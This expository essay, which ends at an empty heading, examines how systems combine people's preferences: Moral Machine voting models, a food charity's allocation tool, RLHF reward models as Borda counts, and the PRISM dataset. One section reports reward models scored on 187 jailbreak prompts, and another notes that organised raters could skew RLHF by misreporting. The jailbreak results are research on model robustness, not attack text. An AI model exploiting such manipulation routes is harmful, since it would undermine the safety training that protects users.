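The Moral Machine began as a study of how people judge these dilemmas. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the same website to build a system that chooses for the car. They intended it as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

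They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers: how many there are of each of the 20 characters, the total, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each person's model is a list of 23 weights, b₁ to b₂₃, one for each of these numbers. An outcome x then has the score

s(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃,

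and the person chooses x over z with probability Φ(s(x) − s(z)), the same normal curve that converts choices into disability weights. The researchers fitted each model to that person's answers alone.

Running 1.3 million models would take too long in a car whose brakes have failed, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance into one summary model with 23 weights. In an emergency, the car would only have to use this model to score each outcome and pick the one with the highest score.

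They also proved that this shortcut gives the same answer as a vote, provided the voters' preferences are distributed as the summary model predicts. The proof relies on a property called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, if 20 per cent of voters rank the options a-c-b, then no more than 20 per cent rank them b-c-a. In the summary model, an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Any voting rule therefore picks the highest-scoring option as a winner, possibly in a tie, if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and if gaining support never hurts an option. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins.

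Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that the choice of voting rule no longer matters. This is true of the summary model, but only because the averaging has already settled that choice. In the three-group population, plurality picks A, the Borda count picks B and average utility picks C. If we treat the utilities in that table as scores, the summary model consists of their averages, which put C first, so all three rules pick C. The rules disagreed because the groups disagreed, and the summary model replaces the groups' disagreement with random variation around a single set of scores.

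Another advantage of the shortcut is that the summary model keeps the same winner when losing options drop out, because the remaining scores don't change. With ordinary rankings, the Borda count can change its winner, which would make a car's choices look arbitrary. Suppose half the voters rank five options x-u-v-y-w and the other half y-w-x-u-v. Then x wins, but if u and v are no longer available, y wins.

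### How well the summary represents the voters

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a vote based on the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging the individual models lost little for this population.

But the test compares models with other models. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas, and the individual models may also be inaccurate. Each has 23 weights fitted to 14 answers, and many different sets of weights would fit those answers equally well. In simulations with invented voters whose true preferences the researchers knew, models fitted to 30 choices found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 10 features and 74.6 per cent with 20. The real voters answered about half as many questions, and their models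 had slightly more features.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few. They point to later work that assumes everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help estimate each person's model. This predicts choices more accurately, but it also pulls the model of a person with unusual views and few answers towards the average, which is awkward in a system meant to let individuals vote.

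Although the average gives each person's model the same weight, people who answer more consistently have more influence, because this formula gives them larger scores. For example, three voters might face a choice between sparing a younger and an older pedestrian. Two of them would spare the older one 76 per cent of the time, so the younger one's score is 0.7 lower in their models. The third would spare the younger one 99.9 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score 3 higher. On average the younger pedestrian is ahead by (3 − 0.7 − 0.7)/3 = 0.53, so the car spares her, although two of the three voters favour the older one. Even if each vote were split according to the voter's percentages, the older pedestrian would win by 50.6 to 49.4. This is the problem of the size of a unit again, with consistency setting the unit. Someone may answer consistently because she cares a great deal,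 or because she follows a simple rule and clicks quickly.

Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers which of two kidney patients should get priority, and used the answers to choose between transplant plans that helped the same number of people. If 90 per cent of respondents prefer a young patient to an old one, that method treats the young patient as nine times as valuable. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about this project, noting that the probability of a choice doesn't measure social value in this way.

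*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, a 2023 paper, raises a different concern, that averaging can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Suppose 70 per cent of voters care only about how many people die, and 30 per cent care only about who is obeying the law. The averaged model gives these considerations weights of 0.7 and 0.3. When they conflict, the minority gets its way only if the legal difference is more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the difference in lives, with both measured on the voters' own scales. If the two kinds of difference follow the same bell curve, this happens in about 26 per cent of disputes, compared with none under a straight majority vote. The minority wins even less often when the groups' priorities are more directly opposed.

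It is also debatable whether anyone should use the data this way. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad said the experiment was meant to be purely descriptive, yet three of its authors helped propose a system that uses its results to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose. They argue that philosophers have failed for centuries to agree on ethical principles, and that aggregated opinion is a reasonable fallback until someone can specify better ones. But choosing which features to give the system already involves a moral judgement. If it receives the characters' gender and profession, it can learn to use them, and the researchers ask whether it should be allowed to base decisions on them.

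### Ages and jobs that a car could not know

Moral Machine respondents had more information than a self-driving car would. The website told them with certainty who was a doctor, who was homeless and who would die. A real car might estimate that a pedestrian is probably a child and that a collision would probably be fatal, but it cannot see that someone is an executive. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions about what a car would know technologically unrealistic, and say they needed them to keep the number of dilemmas manageable.

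The certainty could easily have changed people's answers. Someone who would spare a child over an elderly man might refuse to let a car act on a guess about age that is wrong a third of the time. We can't tell from the data how many people feel this way, because no dilemma included a probability.

Some respondents had too little information in another respect. The pictures were small, and visitors had to click a button to see the written description. The effects were larger among people who had read the description, which suggests that others sometimes didn't recognise the characters. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that many users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they expect most of this noise to cancel out when they combine the models. Random mistakes do tend to cancel, but an assumption that the website gave to everybody, such as perfect knowledge of who will die, affects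 all the answers and remains in the average.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

The dilemmas also had no option to treat both groups the same. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, and randomly assigned them to two versions of a survey. One version asked, for example, whether self-driving cars should save men and kill women or the reverse. The other also let people answer that the cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

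The first version gave much the same results as the Moral Machine, and 87.7 per cent of people chose to save women. In the second version, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment. About 80 per cent chose it even for children and elderly people, despite this being one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives rather than fewer.

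The wording might have favoured the new option, because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In a second study, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it: 92.6 per cent for gender, 88.8 per cent for fitness and 84.7 per cent for status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

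Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but few would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race.

The Moral Machine team argued in a published reply that respondents could already express a wish for equality by deciding on some basis other than age, such as always staying on course. If everyone had done this, the effect of age would have been zero. The team also objected to the wording, since "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" describes the same policy as treating them equally but sounds much worse. The less attractive wording in the second study did lower the share choosing equality, by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

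They then released their own data. After a session, users could set a slider for each preference. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could choose the middle to show that age shouldn't matter. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, more lives, younger lives and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, the most common position was the middle. Social status was the one clear reversal, since people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

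The large number of users makes the slider results look stronger than they are. The website started each slider at its estimate of the user's preference, based on the dilemmas the user had just judged, so anyone who left a slider alone repeated the earlier result. The team found the same pattern when it looked only at people who had moved the slider in question, but a starting position can still influence where people stop.

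Both methods show that the forced choices misrepresented how people want a car to weigh social status. Their results on age conflict, and it isn't clear which is closer to the truth. A summary model fitted only to the forced choices would learn a preference for executives over homeless people that many of the same respondents rejected when asked directly. Adding more respondents would not fix this, because the questions produced the error.

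### A food charity in Pittsburgh

The non-profit 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food and passes it on to places such as food pantries. For each donation, someone has to choose among hundreds of possible recipients. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people connected to the charity to build a system that recommends where each donation should go.

The voters were three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers who deliver the food. Each answered questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and had their own preference model. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings into a recommendation.

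These models were built from much better data than those of the Moral Machine. Many participants judged up to 100 pairs, and according to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, the models predicted participants' choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. The participants also knew the subject, since volunteers know how far they are willing to drive and pantry managers know what their pantries can use. The questions described decisions the charity routinely makes, using facts it could look up.

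The other big difference is that the participants decided how much each group should count. If every model had an equal vote, the recipient organisations would have 35 per cent of the total, donors and volunteers 26 per cent each, and the employees 13 per cent. Those shares would depend only on how many people of each kind joined the study. If a fourth employee had signed up, the employees' share would have risen to 17 per cent.

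Group weights remove that accident, and they can change individual influence a great deal. Suppose the employees received half of the total weight and the recipient organisations a fifth. Each employee's model would then count for 16.7 per cent and each recipient's for 2.5 per cent. A good argument for giving the employees more weight is that they see every donation and every recipient, so they can compare needs that no single pantry manager knows about. A good argument for giving the recipient organisations more weight is that they have the most to lose from a bad allocation, although each also has an interest in receiving more food itself.

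In the Moral Machine, a country's weight depended on how many of its residents happened to visit the project's website. Nobody had to defend the result as fair, and most respondents probably didn't know the weights existed. At the charity, people could openly argue about the weights and change them. This is easier with two dozen people who share a purpose than with 130 countries, whose residents have no common forum for agreeing on the weights.

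Letting participants set the weights doesn't entirely avoid the earlier problem, because when their proposals differ, someone still has to decide how much each one counts. With a simple average, eight recipient representatives would have more say over the weights than three employees, so the researchers' choice of whom to invite still affects the outcome. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, so their interests counted only as far as the other participants considered them.

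*WeBuildAI* reports that participation made the process fairer, improved the algorithm's distribution of food, and helped participants understand algorithms better. Participation also helped reveal inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. Staff can correct such inconsistencies whether or not they adopt the algorithm.

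## Reward models trained on everyone's answers pooled together

The food charity used a separate model for each participant, which preserved their disagreements until the vote. Companies that train chatbots usually pool everyone's comparisons without identifying who made them, and fit a single reward model to them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to the disagreements. They write the utility of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context behind a person's choice, such as her identity, her income, something she knows, the instructions she was following or a passing lapse of attention. The pooled data then show only

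P(a chosen over b) = the share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z),

with ties counting as half.

The main example is an imaginary chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on income, so it learns that mentioning the grant makes an answer worse, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most students are marginally better off, but the poorer ones lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

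Suppose 80 per cent of the customers are high-income students and the rest are low-income students. If including the information lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 20, average utility rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Answers that include it still lose 80 per cent of their comparisons. They would lose most comparisons even with a more representative sample, unless low-income students became the majority, because the comparisons record how many people object but not how much each person gains or loses.

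### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, which can differ from the majority's preference when there are more than two options. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the fitting procedure can set each option's score freely and separately.

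The table below gives Borda scores for the three groups from the first section. Each option's score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two. The last column gives the scores if Group 1 supplies 80 per cent of the answers, Group 2 supplies 15 per cent and Group 3 supplies 5 per cent.

| Option | True shares (55%, 30%, 15%) | Skewed sample (80%, 15%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|
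| A | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 |
| B | 0.45 + 0.85 = 1.30 | 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15 |
| C | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

B wins with the true shares, but A wins with the skewed sample. Group 1 got 80 per cent of the weight because its members answered more often, not because anyone chose that weight. As a result, A, which 45 per cent of the population like least, replaced B, which is everyone's first or second choice. If Groups 2 and 3 keep their two-to-one ratio, A wins whenever Group 1 exceeds 62.5 per cent of the sample. Survey weights could correct the shares, but only if the company had recorded which group each answer came from.

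The proof is short. Fitting adjusts each score until no small change makes the observed choices more probable. For option a, that point comes when its predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) = Σ P(a chosen over b),

where both sums run over the other options b. The right-hand side is the Borda score. Now add one half to each side, as if a had also tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes the same function for every option, and it increases with the option's own score. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher fitted score.

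Only the totals have to match, so the model can be wrong about individual pairs. When it is fitted to the three groups with their true shares, it scores B 0.28 above A and 0.99 above C. It therefore predicts that 57 per cent of people prefer B to A and 73 per cent prefer B to C, when the true figures are 45 and 85 per cent. The two errors cancel in B's total, since 0.57 + 0.73 and 0.45 + 0.85 both equal 1.30.

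Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Zermelo and his successors assumed that the data followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Anderson and colleagues published the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

### Sparse data and neural networks

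Real training data are too sparse to meet the theorem's assumptions. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer so that it can score answers nobody has judged, which means it can't set each score independently.

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences can break a basic guarantee of the Borda count, that an option everyone prefers to another will rank above it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, the best-fitting model ranks one answer above another although every person prefers the second. This happens because the features that distinguish the two answers also affect many other comparisons, and the model gets those right at the expense of the unanimous pair. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These proofs establish that such cases exist,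 but not how often they occur.

Small experiments have supported the theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on artificial options, some of which half the population valued highly and the other half considered worthless. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility.

A reward model may also infer some of the hidden context from the question. When the same researchers mixed data from two sets of labelling instructions, their first models could infer from the prompt which set applied. Similarly, if a student tells the college chatbot about her family's income, a reward model could learn to score grant information higher in conversations like hers. The theorem applies most directly to disagreements where the text gives no indication of the hidden context.

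How developers prepare the data can also change the rule for combining preferences. Some collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model fitted to this data follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the three-group example, this step alone makes A the winner instead of B.

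### Strength of preference

No formula can reliably recover average utility from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations choosing between a and b. In the first, half the people gain 3 from having b instead of a and the other half lose 1, so b is better by 1 on average. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so b is worse by 1 on average. Half of each population prefers b, so the two can't be distinguished from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

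If choices are partly random, they carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people who care more answer more consistently. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this information is not enough to recover average utility from anonymous answers under any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example of how pooled comparisons can miss the size of a minority's loss. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer option 1 by one unit of utility, so they choose it 73 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent hate it and practically never choose it. Option 1 then wins 0.7 × 0.73, or 51 per cent, of all comparisons. It wins whether the minority loses 10 units or 10,000, because the minority already rejects it almost every time and a larger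 loss barely changes its choices.

In the Moral Machine's summary model, consistent voters had extra influence because their individual models contained larger scores. Pooling the answers before fitting a model removes that advantage. Aouad and colleagues find that, compared with a true average of utilities, pooling gives too much weight to people who waver and too little to people who are sure. This may guard against fanatics, but it also discounts people who are sure because they are well informed.

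Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses a over b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), where β measures how sharply choices respond to utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

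(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

With β = 5, someone facing the largest possible difference picks the better option 99.3 per cent of the time, and the formula gives a bound of 2.53. This means that on the worst population, even the best method delivers about 39 per cent of the achievable average utility. With β = 1, the same person picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, and the bound falls to 1.08. Less welfare is lost here when answers are noisier, because they more closely reflect how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

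The proof uses a small minority who get high utility from one special option and none from the rest. Everyone else gets a little utility from each of the other options and none from the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50 to 50, so the data can't show which option is special, even though it has the highest average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion never exceeds the square of the formula, which is 6.4 when β is 5. When β is large, the Borda count's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the best possible.

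These figures ignore the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training. With the penalty, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. The proof uses an answer c that raters often see but the original model almost never writes. Raters mostly compare a and b with c and rarely with each other. A tiny minority who love b can then make b do slightly better against c than a does, although most people mildly prefer a to b. The penalty keeps the model from writing c, so it writes b. This example requires the answers people judge to differ greatly from the answers the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

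### Majorities and irrelevant options

The Borda count can also overrule a clear majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Three of the five people put blue first, but red wins 7 comparisons and blue wins 6, so red comes first. If green drops out, blue wins by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

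The researchers confirmed this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF with all three colours on offer, the model answered red almost every time, but with only red and blue on offer, it answered blue.

A rule can depart from the majority without serving average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population in which the majority and average utility agree on every pair of options, but the Borda count picks a different winner. Sixty per cent of people value option a at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value option b at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average utility and beats each of the other options with 60 per cent of the vote. But b gets 90 per cent of the vote against c, which raises its Borda score to 1.3, compared with 1.2 for a.

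The pooled ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. In the three-group example, B wins because it beats C 85 to 15. If C makes up less than a seventh of the sampled answers, A overtakes B, even though the people and their preferences are the same. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so how often an answer appears may depend on little more than which model generated the options. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to define when two answers are close.

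Shirali and colleagues tested how common this sensitivity is, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated each political group's utilities from its answers and calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23 per cent of the comparison weight between options was enough to change the ranking. The utilities are estimates based on an assumed formula, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how often real reward models would change.

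In one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answer options highest, although Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party each ranked it only second or third. The answer with the highest average utility was "not at all likely", the Republicans' first preference.

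Leaderboards have the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models with a single Bradley-Terry fit. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking is highly sensitive to such choices.

### The case for Borda

A preference for compromise can be reasonable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those that some people love and others hate. In the three-group example, B is the only option that nobody ranks last. That is a respectable reason to choose B for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer, and arguably a better reason than A's 55 per cent majority.

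The Borda count also avoids the dispute about the size of a unit of utility. For each option, each person contributes a number between 0 and 1, the share of options she ranks below it, so nobody can gain influence by having or claiming enormous utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who are mostly critical of the rule, accept that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also prove that, among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, only Borda and its equivalents can work from pooled pairwise data. Plurality, for instance, requires each person's first choice.

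Critics reply that a broadly acceptable answer can be bland. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they rank first because they win 50.3 per cent of comparisons against both long and short ones.

The defence is also weak in the college case. There are only two options, one with the grant information and one without, so there is no compromise option and the Borda count is just a majority vote. And when the sample is badly skewed, as in the last column of the table, the most broadly acceptable option may not win.

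### Incentives to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the three-group example, Group 1 wants A, but B wins by 1.30 to 1.10. If Group 1 members making up 30 per cent of the population claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 1.00 and C's rises to 0.90, so A wins. But if the whole group lies, C's score reaches 1.15 and C, their last choice, wins.

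Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes RLHF vulnerable. They base the warning on earlier work about voting and did not test whether raters lie. A single paid rater would gain little by lying, since she sees only a few pairs and doesn't know how others will answer. An organised group that supplied a large share of the feedback could gain more.

Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive to lie. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more possible winners, any rule that always picks a single winner from people's rankings either can reward someone for lying about their ranking or is a dictatorship. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for learned methods of combining preferences.

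### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The simpler version learns a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts choices with

P(a chosen over b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the normal curve used for disability weights. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range is a sign that people disagree about an answer for reasons the model can't see.

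They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The prompts revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time.

To measure how much context is hidden, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. With the simpler version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture indicated hidden context, even though the method had no information about the two standards.

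They then tested the reward model on 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each one, the model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
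| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rate each answer by the 1st percentile of its range of scores. A harmful answer to a jailbreak scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its range is wide and its 1st percentile is very low. Without this step, the new models did worse than the standard one.

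Caution makes sense here because a harmful answer should be rejected however helpful it is, but it is less suitable for disagreements between groups of people. Information about the Pell Grant also divides users, and a rule that marks down divisive answers could make a chatbot even less likely to mention it. The range shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees or whose objection should count, so developers still have to look at the divisive answers and decide. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend doing this before release.

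### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. The rule gives each option a probability, so that no other set of probabilities would beat this one on average in pairwise votes. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1. If the majority preferences form a balanced cycle, as with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each option gets a third.

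Developers can approximate this by having a language model play a game against another version of itself, in which each tries to write the answer people would prefer. This method, called Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't need a score for each answer. In the colour experiments, a model trained this way chose blue whether or not green was on offer. When preferences formed a balanced cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, while a model trained with RLHF settled arbitrarily on green.

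Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, 2.53 when β is 5. The guarantee holds however the developers sample the pairs and however strong the penalty for moving away from the original model. This gives Nash learning a worst-case advantage over RLHF, but doesn't make it better for every population. If everyone in the three-group example answers according to their ranking, the maximal lottery always picks A, which has the lowest average utility and is the last choice of 45 per cent of people. The maximal lottery solves the problems caused by cycles and irrelevant options, but a minority with a lot at stake still loses every vote.

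### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the single reward model but change how they count errors when fitting it. Standard fitting adjusts the model to match the percentage of people who choose each option. Their sign estimator maximizes only the number of choices in which the model scores the chosen option higher. The exact best fit can be extremely hard to compute, so they use a smooth approximation that works with existing training software.

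The method ranks options correctly by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people deviate from the average as often in one direction as in the other. The majority then always prefers the option with the higher average, so knowing which option the majority prefers is enough to rank them.

*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people based on long questionnaires answered by real Americans. GPT-4o-mini chose between pairs of chatbot answers on their behalf. Standard fitting disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12 per cent of 43,834 pairs, and the sign estimator on 8 per cent. The estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a model to each. The simulated population wasn't exactly symmetric, so the estimator can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. The version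 of the paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026 adds tests on real human feedback, in which the estimator again predicted preferences more accurately than standard fitting.

It fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. In the three-group example, Group 3's utility of 10 for C is far above the average, and no group's is equally far below it. The sign estimator would follow the majorities and rank the options A, B, C, the reverse of their order by average utility. It would also leave out the grant information.

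### Keeping track of who answered

Recovering intensity without such an assumption requires some record of who gave which answers. Shirali and colleagues show that even linking pairs of answers from the same person helps, because researchers can then measure how much people disagree and make a partial correction.

An exact solution is possible with more information. Suppose one person from each group judges the same pair, and the developers keep the pair only when everyone agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person chooses a over b are exp(u(a) − u(b)). Among the pairs kept, the odds that the panel chose a over b are the product of these individual odds, which depends only on the sum of everyone's utility differences. Someone who strongly prefers b will almost never vote for a, so the strength of her preference affects which votes are kept.

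Shirali and colleagues tried this with three simulated groups who liked long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the average preference in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for standard training. But the method discards every disagreement. They prove that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the language model directly on such panels must also discard every disagreement to find the right answer.

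The alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each group and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage. Developers must also decide which groups to distinguish and how much each should count. Shirali and colleagues use equal weight per person as the natural default but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

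## PRISM, a test of how the choice of respondents changes the result

Giving each group its own reward model requires a record of who gave which feedback, which most public feedback datasets lack. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) released the first dataset to link people's ratings of chatbot answers to a detailed survey about each person. They used it to test how the result changes when different people rate the answers.

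PRISM has 1,500 paid participants, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. In an early Anthropic dataset, by contrast, 28 US residents gave more than 80 per cent of the feedback. After the survey, 1,396 PRISM participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

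Other researchers have since used these ratings to train reward models for particular countries. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether people reward qualities such as curiosity and respect. Because companies had already tuned the 21 models, the range of answers was fairly narrow. A later dataset, Community Alignment, was built to address this problem.

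### Who the 1,500 participants were

The 75 countries contributed very unequal numbers of participants. People born in the United States or Britain made up 42 per cent of the total. Nine participants were born in India and four in China, although those two countries together have over a third of the world's population. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, where every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. Participants had to speak fluent English. Sixty-five per cent were white, and 59 per cent had a university degree.

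PRISM matched only its British and American samples to census data, on age, ethnicity and gender. This meant dropping participants, which left 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American one too many white people. The smaller samples also had fewer people to represent differences in income, education and politics.

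### Ratings instead of rankings

Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because they encourage personal judgements and show how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. Researchers can also turn ratings into rankings, but can't do the reverse.

The main drawback is that low scores are hard to interpret. If one person rates two answers 75 and 70 and another rates them 20 and 5, the second may be a harsh marker, and rescaling her scores before averaging would make sense. But her scores may also be low because companies tuned all the models to please other people, and the models serve her badly. Rescaling would then erase the evidence of this. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart from their data, although raw and rescaled scores rank the 21 models in practically the same order.

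Sliders are also imprecise. In 44 cases, a participant received identical answers from two or more models, and the scores differed by 5.8 points on average. In 40 other cases, different people rated the same answer to the same message, and the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. For example, when three people asked whether God exists and a model replied "yes", they scored the answer 71, 17 and 17. These cases are few, and many are greetings, but the gap between people is too large to be explained by imprecise sliders.

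The researchers later thought it might have been better to collect rankings, or both rankings and ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected both from 530 of the same people in 2025. A participant's highest-rated model out of four was also their first-ranked model in only 69 per cent of trials.

### A random walk between models

To rank the models, the researchers first converted the ratings into wins and losses. If a person scored one model's answer more than 5 points above another's, the model with the higher score won. A gap of 5 points or less was a tie, which gave each model one win and one loss.

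They then simulated a random walk. At each step the walk is at one model, and the computer picks one of the other 20 at random as a challenger. The walk moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model, and otherwise stays where it is:

P(moving from i to j) = (1/20) × j's share of wins against i.

The proportion of time the walk spends at each model eventually settles to a fixed value, which is the model's score. The method is called Pairwise Rank Centrality and is related to Google's PageRank. Beating a popular model raises a model's score more than beating an unpopular one, because the walk is at the popular one more often.

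Unlike with the pooled reward models in the previous section, the result doesn't depend on how often each pair of models was compared, because every challenger is equally likely to be chosen. But near-copies of a model can still distort the ranking.

With the three groups from the first section, the walk spends 45 per cent of its time at B, 38 per cent at A and 17 per cent at C, which is the same order as the Borda count gives. The walk treats a win by 6 points and a win by 60 points alike, so it discards most of what the ratings show about strength of preference. When the researchers tried other rules, including a simple average of scores, the top and bottom of the ranking barely changed, but some models in the middle moved.

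### How ranks moved, and how much was noise

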